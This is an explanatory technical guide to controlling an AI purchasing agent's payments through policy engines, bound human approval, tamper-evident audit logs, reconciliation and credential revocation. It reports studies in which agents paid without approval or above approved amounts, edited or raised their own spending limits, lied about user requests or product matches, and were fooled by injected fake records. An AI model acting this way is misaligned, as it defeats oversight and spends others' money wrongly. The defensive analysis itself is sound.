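Cloudflare's wallet compares each payment with a few fixed limits. A policy engine is a program outside the payer that checks each proposed payment against fixed rules. It can also use other facts, such as whether the firm already has an open order for the same boxes. It then allows the payment, denies it or refers it to a person.

### One decision step by step

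Suppose the purchasing agent wants to pay Supplier A $420 for boxes.

1. The agent's software sends the account number, amount, currency and order number to a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the payment service.
2. The gateway looks up facts that the agent can't alter, including the approved accounts, today's spending and whether the firm has paid this account before.
3. The engine applies the rules to the request and the facts.
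4. The engine returns its answer, which the gateway records.
5. The gateway makes the payment, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.

The gateway is the enforcement point. Only the gateway holds the card token or signing key, so the agent can't pay without going through it. Because the policy engine only returns decisions, the firm can test new rules on old orders without moving money.

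If the policy engine accepts the agent's word that it has verified the supplier, injected text can make the agent claim this falsely. The example policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires an instruction to come from the principal or the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), but something other than the agent has to establish where the instruction came from. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested a scenario in which the agent falsely reported that a user had requested a change, and that claim alone was enough to skip approval.

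It is also worth having the policy engine check receipts and list prices. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested AI models on payment tasks and found that repeat charges and above-list prices made up 112 of 141 recorded scam events. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for the same data, while Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. If the firm's receipts identify the item, an engine with access to them could refuse the second charge whichever model the agent uses.

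### The purchasing agent's rules in Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. The firm's rules could look like this:

```
package purchasing

default decision := "deny"

within_limits if {
  input.request.currency == "USD"
  input.request.amount > 0
  input.request.account in data.approved_accounts
  input.facts.spent_today + input.request.amount <= 2000
}

routine if {
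  input.request.amount <= 500
  input.facts.paid_before == true
}

decision := "allow" if { within_limits; routine }
decision := "ask" if { within_limits; not routine }
```

The agent supplies the values under `request`, and the gateway supplies those under `facts`. All the conditions inside a pair of braces must hold. A person now decides on payments above $500, which was previously the cap, and on first payments to approved suppliers.

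| Proposed payment | Spent today | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $420 to Supplier A | $900 | Allow | Every condition holds |
| $560 to Supplier A | $900 | Ask | Above $500 |
| $560 to Supplier A | $1,600 | Deny | The total would be $2,160 |
| $300 to an approved supplier the firm has never paid | $900 | Ask | First payment |
| $300 to an unlisted account | $900 | Deny | Not an approved account |
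| $420 to Supplier A | Unknown | Deny | The daily limit can't be checked |

Nobody can approve the third or fifth payment from the approval screen until someone changes the daily limit or the supplier list. *Trident* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, similarly denies requests automatically if they break its root policy or exhaust the budget. It sends a request to the user only if the request breaks the narrower rules for the current task.

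The gateway still has to reserve the money in the same step as the check, and `spent_today` has to include those reservations. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, counts them. *APEX* calculates daily spending only from settled payments, which would leave out payments still in progress.

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, uses permit and forbid rules. It denies any request that no permit rule covers, and one matching forbid rule overrides every permit. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so to support a third result, requiring human approval, the gateway would have to make a second check on whether the agent may request approval for the payment.

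Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so missing data can disable a spending limit. If a forbid rule for the daily limit reads a total that is missing, Cedar skips that rule, and a permit rule may let the payment through. The firm can avoid this by making the daily limit a condition of the permit rule, which Cedar then skips if the total is missing.

Engines also differ in how they combine rules. AESP allows a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it. Suppose the firm already allows $500 to any approved supplier and, after a dispute, adds a policy of "at most $200 to Supplier B". Under AESP the new policy has no effect, because the old one still permits $500. In Cedar, a forbid rule for payments to Supplier B above $200 would enforce the $200 limit.

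### Defaults, bypasses and outages

The first rule in the Rego example denies requests by default. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in 1975 because a mistake in a system of explicit permissions usually blocks a legitimate request, which someone soon complains about, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows a request that should have been blocked, which may go unnoticed.

New spending rules should be on by default. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway for LLM requests that turns them on automatically, because a cap that someone forgot to enable "silently does nothing". A separate setting determines whether a rule can block requests. A firm has to check both settings, or its policy engine may log a forbidden $3,000 payment and still let it through.

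Saltzer and Schroeder also called for complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access. The purchasing agent therefore cannot have a card number saved in its browser, a bank login in its files, or a wallet key on its computer, because it could use any of these to pay without going through the gateway. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud servers, enforces complete mediation by limiting the agent's network connections to its AI model and the gateway.

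If the policy engine stops responding, the gateway should refuse payments or hold them. Paying without a check would give an attacker a reason to crash the engine. Refusing or holding payments means that an outage delays every order, so a firm that can't accept the delay could keep a small prefunded wallet for emergencies. The gateway could instead ask a person to approve each payment during an outage, but a long outage would produce a large number of requests.

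The gateway should also limit repeated attempts. In the part of *APort Vault* where models had no permission to pay at all, 4,960 runs produced 9,385 refused transfer requests, so models often tried again after a refusal.

### Who may change the rules

The agent must not be able to edit its own rules, even for a good reason. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026), models changed their own limits in response to ordinary requests when nothing stopped them. Prohibitions in the prompt worked only when a request used the same words. A check that ran when a model tried to write to its settings stopped every change to a protected setting, but it didn't cover changes made through a command line. The study was small, with two main models and six wordings per type of request.

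According to AI Pulse Daily Brief, a newsletter, Amazon Web Services and the OpenClaw Foundation published a payment design in August 2026 in which the agent spends from a budget it cannot set. AESP requires human authorisation, up to a fingerprint or similar check, for any change that broadens an agent's permissions. Changes that only narrow permissions can be easier to make, so that anyone at the firm who suspects a problem can lower the daily limit at once.

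The supplier list and the spending ledger need the same protection as the rules. An attacker who adds an account to `approved_accounts` doesn't have to edit the Rego file. If the purchasing agent also maintains the firm's supplier records, the engine needs a separate list that only a person can change.

### APort Vault

APort Vault measured how much protection a policy engine adds to a model's own refusals. Between March and August 2026, people competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to talk an AI agent into sending money from a simulated bank. Uchi Uchibeke, who ran the contest, then replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models from eight companies, with and without a policy engine checking each transfer.

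Three of the five levels had an allow-list of one or three payees. The results there were:

| Runs at the levels with an allow-list | Without the engine | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Money went to a forbidden payee | 140 | 0 |

The engine achieved this while still allowing a successful payment in 25,370 runs. It refused 187 of 25,640 transfer requests, 148 because of the payee and the rest because of an invalid amount, a broken limit or a missing audit code.

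The engine had no failures in the test, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. The runs with the engine came from only 790 contest sessions, and attacks from the same session tend to be similar, so Uchibeke counted sessions rather than runs. If a fraction *p* of sessions could defeat the engine, the chance of seeing no failures in 790 sessions would be (1 − *p*)^790. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/790, or 0.38%. So, with 95% confidence, attackers like these could defeat the engine in at most 0.38% of sessions.

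The models without the engine failed 140 times, but all of these failures came from 24 sessions, and one session produced 67. One group of attacks accounted for 111 of the failures and fooled seven of the 14 models. These attacks included a fake record showing that the bank had already verified the payee. The engine was unaffected because it compared the actual payee with the list and didn't read the conversation.

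Even without the engine, forbidden payments occurred in fewer than 0.2% of runs, and five models made none. A good model alone may still not be enough, because the prize money was modest and an untested attack might work on a model that resisted these. With the engine, blocking forbidden payments depends on whether the rules are right and whether the agent can bypass them.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the engine, and designed, ran and analysed the test. The main outcome comes from recorded transfers rather than anyone's judgement, and most of the data is public, so others can check the count. The test included no legitimate customers, so it can't show how often the engine would block a genuine order. It also doesn't show that the payments to approved payees were wanted, since attackers had prompted all of them.

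### Limits on value lost

A cap on the amount sent doesn't suit an agent that exchanges one asset for another. A $500 cap blocks a legitimate exchange of $10,000 in USDC for ether, in which the firm gets nearly all the value back, but allows one in which the firm sends $400 and gets nothing back.

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, proposes limiting the loss instead. For each transaction, the loss is

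L = value sent − value received − payments to approved payees

and the transaction must satisfy two conditions, shown here with the settings from Ghosh's tests:

L ≤ 3% × V + $25

losses so far + L ≤ $5,000

V is the value sent, not counting payments to approved payees. If the agent exchanges $10,000 for ether worth $9,950, the loss, L, is $50, which is below the $325 limit. If the ether is worth only $9,500, L is $500 and the guard refuses to sign. A $320 payment to Supplier A has a loss of zero because Supplier A is an approved payee. Separate caps limit how much each payee can receive.

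The guard runs each transaction on a copy of the blockchain to predict its effects. Before the real transaction runs, an attacker may move the market price or replace the exchange's code. The guard therefore attaches conditions to the transaction, such as a minimum amount of ether, and the wallet's program cancels the whole transaction if any condition fails.

Before signing, a solver (software that searches for counterexamples) checks that every outcome meeting those conditions also satisfies the loss limit. It allows prices to differ by 0.5% from their expected values. In the $10,000 exchange, the wallet might accept 1% less ether than the trial run produced, worth $9,850.50. In the worst case USDC is worth 0.5% more than expected and ether 0.5% less:

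L = $10,050 − $9,801.25 = $248.75

The limit at those prices is $326.50, so the guard can sign.

Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios, and it prevented 131 of the 140 harmful ones and passed 117 of the 120 harmless ones. In 50 of the harmful scenarios, conditions changed between the check and the transaction. A guard that relied on the trial run alone missed all 50, and a fixed allow-list missed 40, but no attacker gained anything against the full system. The nine harmful scenarios that the system failed to prevent all involved a long series of exchanges that each lost slightly less than the limit. The $5,000 budget held the total loss in those cases to between $4,530 and $4,760.

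The budget also counts ordinary fees and price differences, so it eventually blocks legitimate trades. In five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, it blocked nine of the 200. Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the success rates may not hold for attacks an agent would meet in practice. The guard must also hold the signing key, and it checks only transactions, not permits.

### Language models as judges

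The fixed rules in the Rego example don't stop the agent from ordering $450 of toner that nobody needs. An LLM judge could catch this by comparing the order with the firm's request. Ghosh compared one such judge, Claude Opus 5.5, with other defences on 60 harmful scenarios, five for each of 12 types. The table shows how many of the five scenarios each defence prevented for six of those types.

| Attack | Allow-list | Judge | Judge with trial run | Proof-Gated Signing |
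|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice payment goes to the attacker | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Fake exchange | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Price manipulated after the check | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Exchange's code replaced after the check | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Fake transfer service | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow drain within the limits | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of all 60 attacks, the judge prevented 58.3% and Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3%. The judge was useful against price manipulation because it detected that the agent had set no minimum price, a risk that was visible before any harm occurred. Showing the judge the trial run made it more effective against the fake exchange, but less effective when an attacker replaced the exchange's code after the trial run, because the trial run showed no problem.

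A judge's performance also depends on who describes the payment. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 LLMs decide whether to approve requested actions. The models refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description, compared with 98% when they read a description that trusted software had produced from the actual request. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by that text, the figure would have been about 2%.

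A judge that detects a problem may not stop the payment. In *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), a judge could allow, flag or block trades in a simulated market. It flagged most of the requests it identified as suspicious, but a flag didn't delay the trade. Some agents had instructions to promote a token and then sell it to their followers, a scheme spread over many messages and trades that each looked ordinary.

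An LLM judge is therefore safest as an addition to the fixed rules. If it can change "allow" to "ask" but never "deny" to "allow", an attacker who fools it gains nothing beyond what the rules already permit. However, the person who approves payments will have more questions to answer.

### Approval of the exact payment

Telling an agent to wait for approval does not ensure that it will. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on simulated banking tasks that required approval for a particular action and amount. Among attempts in which the agent carried out such an action, it acted without approval or departed from the approved amount in 17 of 64 with a Gemini model, 13 of 63 with Sol, 11 of 61 with Opus and none of 67 with Grok. In one case, the agent had approval to transfer only $43,650 but transferred $51,800 after reading that a revised request was still pending. A gateway that held the money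 until approval arrived would have stopped that transfer.

The approval also has to cover one specific payment. EU Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires this for remote payments and calls it dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either must invalidate the code.

For an autonomous payer, the gateway can do this as follows when the agent proposes a $560 order:

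1. The gateway stores the full payment and computes its hash.
2. It produces a description from the stored payment, not from the agent's explanation: "$560.00 to Supplier A, account 44170092, order 1182".
3. An employee reads the description on a phone that the agent can't access and approves with a fingerprint.
4. The phone signs a message that contains the hash and a number valid for this approval only.
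5. The gateway checks the signature, makes the stored payment and marks the approval as used.

If 560 stands for the whole payment, the toy hash from the measured-boot example gives 96. An attempt to use the approval for $650 fails because 650 hashes to 65, not 96. The approval should also expire, so nobody can use it weeks later for an order the firm has since cancelled.

The display matters as much as the signature. A phone's passkey signs the hash but doesn't show what the hash represents, so the employee relies on the page that describes the payment. Bybit's signers approved a transfer after seeing it only on an altered page. In tests reported in *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), seven of ten models raised their own spending caps at least once when the agent could access the approval channel.

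Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that no protocol can guarantee human approval if everything the person sees and sends passes through a machine the agent controls. A guarantee requires a trusted device outside that machine, and the device must attest to the keys it creates. Most authenticator apps and hardware wallets don't meet the paper's requirements. The prototype, Countersign, meets them with a phone app or a Ledger device.

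### What binding stopped in tests

Kodathala and colleagues compared several kinds of approval in 27,108 scripted trials. Approvals that weren't tied to an exact action failed every time an attacker changed the action afterwards or reused the approval. Their own system, which follows roughly the steps above, stopped both kinds of attack. They also examined existing software for running agents, and in four of the eight cases they could measure, someone could still change an action after a person approved it.

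In a set of simulated attacks where the agent lied about what it was doing, 54% succeeded when the approver read the agent's account and 3% when the approver read the gateway's trusted description. These approvers were programs that compared the description with the task. Another simulated approver accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, so the gateway's description made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation. The firm's approval screen should therefore leave out the agent's explanation.

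Using a separate phone didn't improve the results over a trusted screen on the agent's computer, but none of the tests let the attacker alter that screen. The argument for using a phone is that it could protect against attacks like the one on Bybit, which these tests didn't include.

### Approval fatigue

None of this ensures that people read what they approve. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, repeated requests got an unwanted action past a simulated human in 45–60% of trials, even with limits on the number of requests. The researchers assumed how often the simulated human would miss something, so the figure illustrates the problem but doesn't measure human behaviour.

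Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, a second left the decisions to an LLM, and a third wrote rules in advance that marked actions as allow, ask or never.

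The group with rules did worst. Its block rate for unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points lower than the LLM's. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. An "ask" rule protects less than a "never" rule, although a business might be more careful than these participants, who weren't risking their own money.

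Standing approvals reduce how often users are asked, but they make each careless approval more harmful. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' attack scenarios, offering an "allow similar" option raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70% against a simulated person who often approved without reading. Trident instead lets the user approve one exact request once, and treats a lasting exception as a change to the rules.

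The threshold should be high enough that the engine rarely needs to request approval, as $500 is for this firm. The agent could still avoid an approval request by splitting a purchase, as with the $1,350 machine part, so the engine should also request approval when the week's payments to one supplier exceed $600. Kodathala and colleagues found that a similar rule for running totals stopped every attempt to split a payment.

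## Audit trails and disputes

An audit trail is a lasting record of what the payer requested and what happened. It can shorten the time in which losses build up, though it can't stop a payment. If a thief spends the purchasing agent's full $2,000 limit every day, a firm that checks its records each evening loses about $2,000 before it notices, while one that checks weekly can lose $14,000. The record also shows which credential was used for the bad payments, so the firm can revoke it and keep buying with the others. Banks and suppliers usually want evidence before they return any money.

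### What one entry contains

The gateway should write an entry for every request, including those it refuses. For a $420 order of boxes, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The firm | Whose money was it? |
| Payer | Purchasing agent, software version 3.2 | Which agent or device asked? |
| Credential | Hash of the card token | What should the firm withdraw? |
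| Rule version | Spending rules of 1 December | Which limits applied at the time? |
| Request | $420.00 to account 44170092, order 1190 | What did the agent ask for? |
| Decision | Allowed at 10:14; $900 already spent that day | Why did the payment go through? |
| Signature | Gateway's signature over the entry | Who wrote the entry? |
| Settlement reference | Processor's payment number | Which bank record belongs to it? |

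The settlement reference doesn't exist when the gateway decides, so the gateway adds it later in a second, linked entry. *Provable Authority* handles returns and disputes the same way, with a supplement that leaves the original record unchanged.

According to Gong, such entries have no common format. An IETF draft (2026) lists minimum fields for AI agents' logs, including the agent, the user, the action, the decision and the time. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this minimum omits details such as the recipient. That would be a serious gap for payments, because an entry reading "transfer allowed" is of little use without the payee and amount. The IETF draft also advises services to log a token's hash or identifier instead of the full token, which a thief could copy from the log.

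Audit logs are faster to investigate when they store information in separate fields instead of free text. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) searched the records of an artificial incident for the check that had evaluated a harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one.

### Hash chains

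A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. It uses the same rule as the register in measured boot:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

Suppose 32, 42 and 45 stand for entries about payments of $320, $420 and $450. Someone later changes the second payment to $120. With the toy hash from the measured-boot example, the chain changes as follows:

| Entry | Original: input → hash | Altered: input → hash |
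|---|---|---|
| First | 0032 → 54 | 0032 → 54 |
| Second | 5442 → 03 | 5412 → 12 |
| Third | 0345 → 06 | 1245 → 62 |

An auditor who kept the 06 will notice the change. To an auditor without it, the altered log looks consistent, because whoever controls the log can recompute every later hash.

Chains are also slow to check. To prove that one old entry belongs to the log, the firm has to supply data for every entry after it.

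### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, use a Merkle tree instead. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. With a fourth payment of $360, the toy version has three levels:

| Level | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Entries | 32 → 54; 42 → 18; 45 → 85; 36 → 35 |
| Pairs | 5418 → 02; 8535 → 01 |
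| Root | 0201 → 49 |

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For the $420 payment, the firm gives its bank the entry and two hashes, 54 and 01. The bank hashes 42 to get 18, then 5418 to get 02, then 0201 to get 49, and compares 49 with the root it received earlier. It doesn't need to see the other three payments.

The proof needs one hash for each level below the root, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels below the root can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries, so a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach give a proof size of 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

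A consistency proof shows that the firm has only added entries to the log since the last check. Suppose the auditor stored the root 02 when the log had two entries. The firm now supplies the hash 01, and the auditor confirms that 0201 hashes to the new root, 49, so the first two entries must be unchanged. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, use both proofs for public logs of website certificates. Their consistency proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

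### Copies outside the payer's control

The purchasing agent must not hold the only copy of the log. An intruder who controls the agent could delete the log or build a new tree with a new root, and a disk failure would also destroy the evidence. The gateway should keep the log and send each root to another party.

Even then, a dishonest log keeper can show one version to the bank and another to the auditor, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their design. The bank and auditor can detect the mismatch by comparing the roots they received. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering will go undetected if nobody checks the log.

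Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing those to the last entry because no entry follows it. The Merkle tree detected all of them. Only roots published on a blockchain exposed a second version of the log's history.

Publishing one root for every 100 events cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network, or about a quarter of a cent per root. At four orders a day, the purchasing agent would need 25 working days to fill a batch of 100, and an intruder could rewrite the entries before their root was published. The firm should therefore publish a root every evening or after every payment. Emailing the root to an outside accountant also works if the other side in a dispute trusts the accountant.

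### False and missing entries

A valid proof shows that an entry hasn't changed since the log keeper committed to it, but the entry may have been false from the start, or the log keeper may have left another one out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with the software that runs a coding agent and writes its record. They made the software omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and the record's hash chain verified in all 28.

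Records can also be incomplete without any interference. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, refused actions the model had requested and recorded neither the requests nor the refusals.

Zhao proves that, however good the cryptography, an auditor can't establish from an agent's own log alone that every payment complied with the rules. The agent could make a forbidden payment, leave it out, and produce the same log as if it had made only the permitted payments. The log may still contain evidence that a rule was broken, but to establish full compliance, the auditor needs a complete record that the agent doesn't write.

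### Reconciliation and alerts

Payments have such a record already, in the bank statement or the blockchain. Reconciliation compares it with the firm's log in both directions.

| Bank or blockchain | Firm's log | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | No entry | Stolen credential, or a payment that bypassed the gateway |
| No payment | Allowed request | Failed or delayed payment |
| $450 | $420 | Overcharge or altered entry |
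| Two payments | One order | Duplicate after a timeout |

A payment with no matching log entry may not be theft, since an employee may have used the same card. The firm can remove that doubt by giving the agent its own card or wallet, so that every payment from it should have a log entry. The firm also has to compare orders with invoices and deliveries, because a bank statement doesn't show that two suppliers sent the same boxes.

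Comparing a log with an outside record works much better than reading the log carefully. Dai and colleagues took a set of agents' records, changed one detail in each, and asked AI models and people to find the altered ones. They then compared records from another set of runs with a ledger kept outside the agent's software.

| Method | Altered records detected | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
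| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with outside ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

Because the test included only 84 clean records, the comparison's actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%. The records came from coding tasks, so the rates for payments may differ. The test measured accuracy, not speed. How quickly a firm detects a bad payment depends mainly on how often it runs the comparison. A program can check a blockchain within seconds of a transfer, while a bank may take days to post the final record of a card payment.

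Alerts can flag unusual activity, such as a run of refused requests or a sudden rise in orders from one supplier, before the next reconciliation. If 5% of transactions trigger a false alarm, an agent that makes 20 orders a week causes one false alarm a week, which somebody can investigate. An agent that makes 300 one-cent data purchases a day would cause 15 a day, and people would soon ignore them. For those purchases, the firm should set alerts on the daily total.

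### Getting the money back

How much a firm can recover depends heavily on how the agent paid.

| Payment | Possible recovery | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Chargeback, usually at the merchant's expense | The agent appeared to have authority |
| Bank transfer | Refund by the bank or payee | The bank followed the agreed security procedure |
| Stablecoin | Freeze by the issuer | The thief moves or exchanges the money first |
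| Cryptocurrency without an issuer | Voluntary return by the recipient | Nobody can freeze or reverse the transfer |

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a review of US rules by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that a user who gives an agent credentials is normally responsible for what the agent does with them. The exceptions are when the bank already knew the user had withdrawn the agent's authority or when the bank broke its own security procedures. The log should therefore record exactly when the user told the bank to block the agent.

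Consumers who pay by credit card have the best chance of recovering a disputed payment. An agent that exceeds its instructions may still have "apparent authority", which makes the payment authorised. But the cardholder can still dispute goods that didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss. Goodwin expects some people to dispute purchases this way just because they dislike them. Businesses have fewer of these legal rights, so the purchasing agent's firm would depend more on the card network's rules.

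Bank transfers are harder to recover. Under US rules for commercial payments and wires, an unauthorised payment generally still binds the customer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. In the UK and EU, payment providers generally have to refund consumers for unauthorised payments. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that customers may exploit this by blaming their agents.

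A stablecoin's issuer can sometimes stop stolen money from moving. Circle, for example, can block an address from sending or receiving USDC. The freeze doesn't return the money to the firm that lost it, which may then need a court order or help from the police. It also comes too late if the thief has already exchanged the USDC for ether, which has no issuer that can freeze it.

Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum escrow standard in which a contract holds the money until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. This protects the buyer from a seller who delivers nothing, but a compromised evaluator could release the money anyway.

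Good evidence may also help the merchant. In *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026), merchants' win rate in chargeback disputes was 11 percentage points higher with AI-written summaries of the evidence. The cases were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain part of the gain.

### What AP2 records settle

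Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) presents AP2 as a way to record and prove what the user authorised. AP2's own specification makes a narrower claim, that mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw" once a verifier has checked them. It does not cover how to resolve disputes or how long anyone must keep the records.

Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the payment company has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The article proposes adding a shared task reference to every company's records and tying it to limits the user has approved.

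AP2 would probably have helped in that case, because a retailer that required a mandate would have found none for the shirt. It helps less when the agent has a mandate and chooses badly. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that signed mandates don't show that the basket matched the person's request. In an example from *RAILS* (2026), an agent with permission to replace a laptop charger buys a 65-watt model for $45 when the user needs 100 watts. The agent reports that the charger matches, and an automated checker accepts the claim. *RAILS* would settle the question with a receipt from a party that has no stake in the outcome.

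Even complete records don't determine who pays. Like Wagman, David Tilbury of the law firm Pinsent Masons sees no guidance yet on how to divide the loss. Goodwin expects disputes between users and agent providers to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. AP2 can supply much of that record. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but Stuff reports that it doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

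The firm should also keep its own copies. AP2 names only the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate, which lists the goods. If the purchasing agent loses its copy, the firm has to ask Supplier A for the evidence it needs against Supplier A.

### Privacy

A log detailed enough to settle disputes also reveals a lot about the people involved. A firm's log shows which employees approved which orders, and a car's charging records show where its driver was and when.

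One remedy is to keep only hashes in the permanent log and store the details separately, encrypted. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, can make old details unreadable while the hash chain still verifies. Each hash should also cover a random value, as in AP2, so that nobody can recover the details by guessing. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so that a firm can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand. However, all the keys in a batch come from one batch key, so a court that obtained it could read the whole batch.

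Erasing details early protects employees and drivers but weakens the firm's position in later disputes. The hash can still confirm a copy that someone else kept, but it can't restore an erased invoice. The firm therefore has to keep the details at least until the deadline for disputing the payment. Payments on a public blockchain remain visible even if the firm erases them from its own log.

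## Revocation

Revoking a credential means withdrawing its authority before it expires. Once the firm's records show that a thief has used one of the purchasing agent's credentials, the firm has to get every verifier that accepts the credential to stop. The revocation takes full effect only when all of them have stopped.

### Four delays

Suppose a supplier accepts the agent's orders on account if they come with a valid certificate, and downloads a list of withdrawn certificates every evening at 7:30. A thief copies the certificate's private key at 9 a.m.

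| Stage | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The firm's 6 p.m. check finds an order that isn't in its log | 9 hours |
| Decision | At 7 p.m. an employee confirms that no colleague placed the order and reports the theft | 1 hour |
| Publication | The certificate's issuer publishes a new list at 8 p.m. | 1 hour |
| Last verifier obeys | The supplier downloads the new list at 7:30 the next evening | 23.5 hours |

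The new list came out half an hour after the supplier's daily download, so the thief had almost another day. With hourly downloads, the fraud would have ended at 8:30 on the first evening. The firm can shorten the first two stages itself, by checking its records more often and agreeing in advance who may stop the agent. The last two depend on the method of revocation.

### How verifiers learn of a withdrawal

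A certificate revocation list is a signed file that lists the serial numbers of an issuer's withdrawn certificates. One download covers all of that issuer's certificates, so the issuer doesn't learn which one the verifier is checking.

A status list does the same job with as little as one bit per credential. Each credential contains its position in the list. If the list is 00000100, the credential at position 5, counting from zero, is no longer valid. A list for a million credentials takes 125 kilobytes before compression. With two bits per credential, the issuer can also mark a credential as suspended.

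With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the verifier queries the issuer about one certificate and receives a signed response, which may be hours or days old because issuers often reuse responses. If no response arrives, the verifier has to accept the certificate or refuse it. Web browsers have usually accepted it, so an attacker who can block the request can keep using a revoked certificate. A payment verifier that receives no response should refuse the transaction or allow only a small amount.

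OAuth has separate mechanisms for revoking a token and for checking whether it is still active. Token revocation, defined in RFC 7009, lets the agent's software request that the authorization server invalidate a token. The standard doesn't provide for notifying payment servers, so a server that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires. With token introspection, a bank's payment server queries the authorization server to check whether a token is still active. If it does this before every payment, a revocation takes effect at the next payment, but an outage of the authorization server stops all payments.

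The issuer can also push a signed message to every verifier as soon as it withdraws a credential. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardises such messages. They can arrive within seconds, but the issuer has to know who all the verifiers are.

Short-lived credentials don't require a revocation message, because the issuer can simply stop renewing them. A stolen copy expires even if nobody has noticed the theft. However, a thief who controls the computer that requests renewals can keep renewing the credential until someone detects the intrusion.

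| Method | Delay once the issuer acts | Load | What the issuer learns | Verifier without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the next download | One download per period | Nothing about single payments | Uses its last list |
| Online status check | Age of the reused answer | Up to one request per check | Which certificate the verifier checks, and when | Gets no new answer |
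| Token introspection | None, unless the verifier reuses answers | Up to one request per payment | When the payer uses the token | Gets no answer |
| Token revocation | None at the issuer; elsewhere, until the verifier asks or the token expires | One request per withdrawal | Nothing about single payments | Doesn't find out |
| Status list | Until the next download | One small download per period | Nothing about single payments | Uses its last list |
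| Pushed event | Usually seconds | One message per verifier | Nothing about single payments | Finds out on reconnecting |
| Short-lived credential | Until it expires | One renewal per period | When the payer renews | Needs only a correct clock |

### Let's Encrypt's move to short lifetimes

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates, has tried several of these methods on a very large scale. According to heise online's *Schedule published*, it started with OCSP and had no plans for revocation lists until 2022. It shut down OCSP on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists.

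Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason Let's Encrypt ended the service. Each request revealed which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting, and a court could have forced Let's Encrypt to collect that information. The load was also heavy, peaking at about 340 billion requests a month. With an add-on called stapling, the website avoids the privacy problem by fetching the signed answer itself and presenting it with its certificate, but heise online reports that stapling didn't catch on with browser makers.

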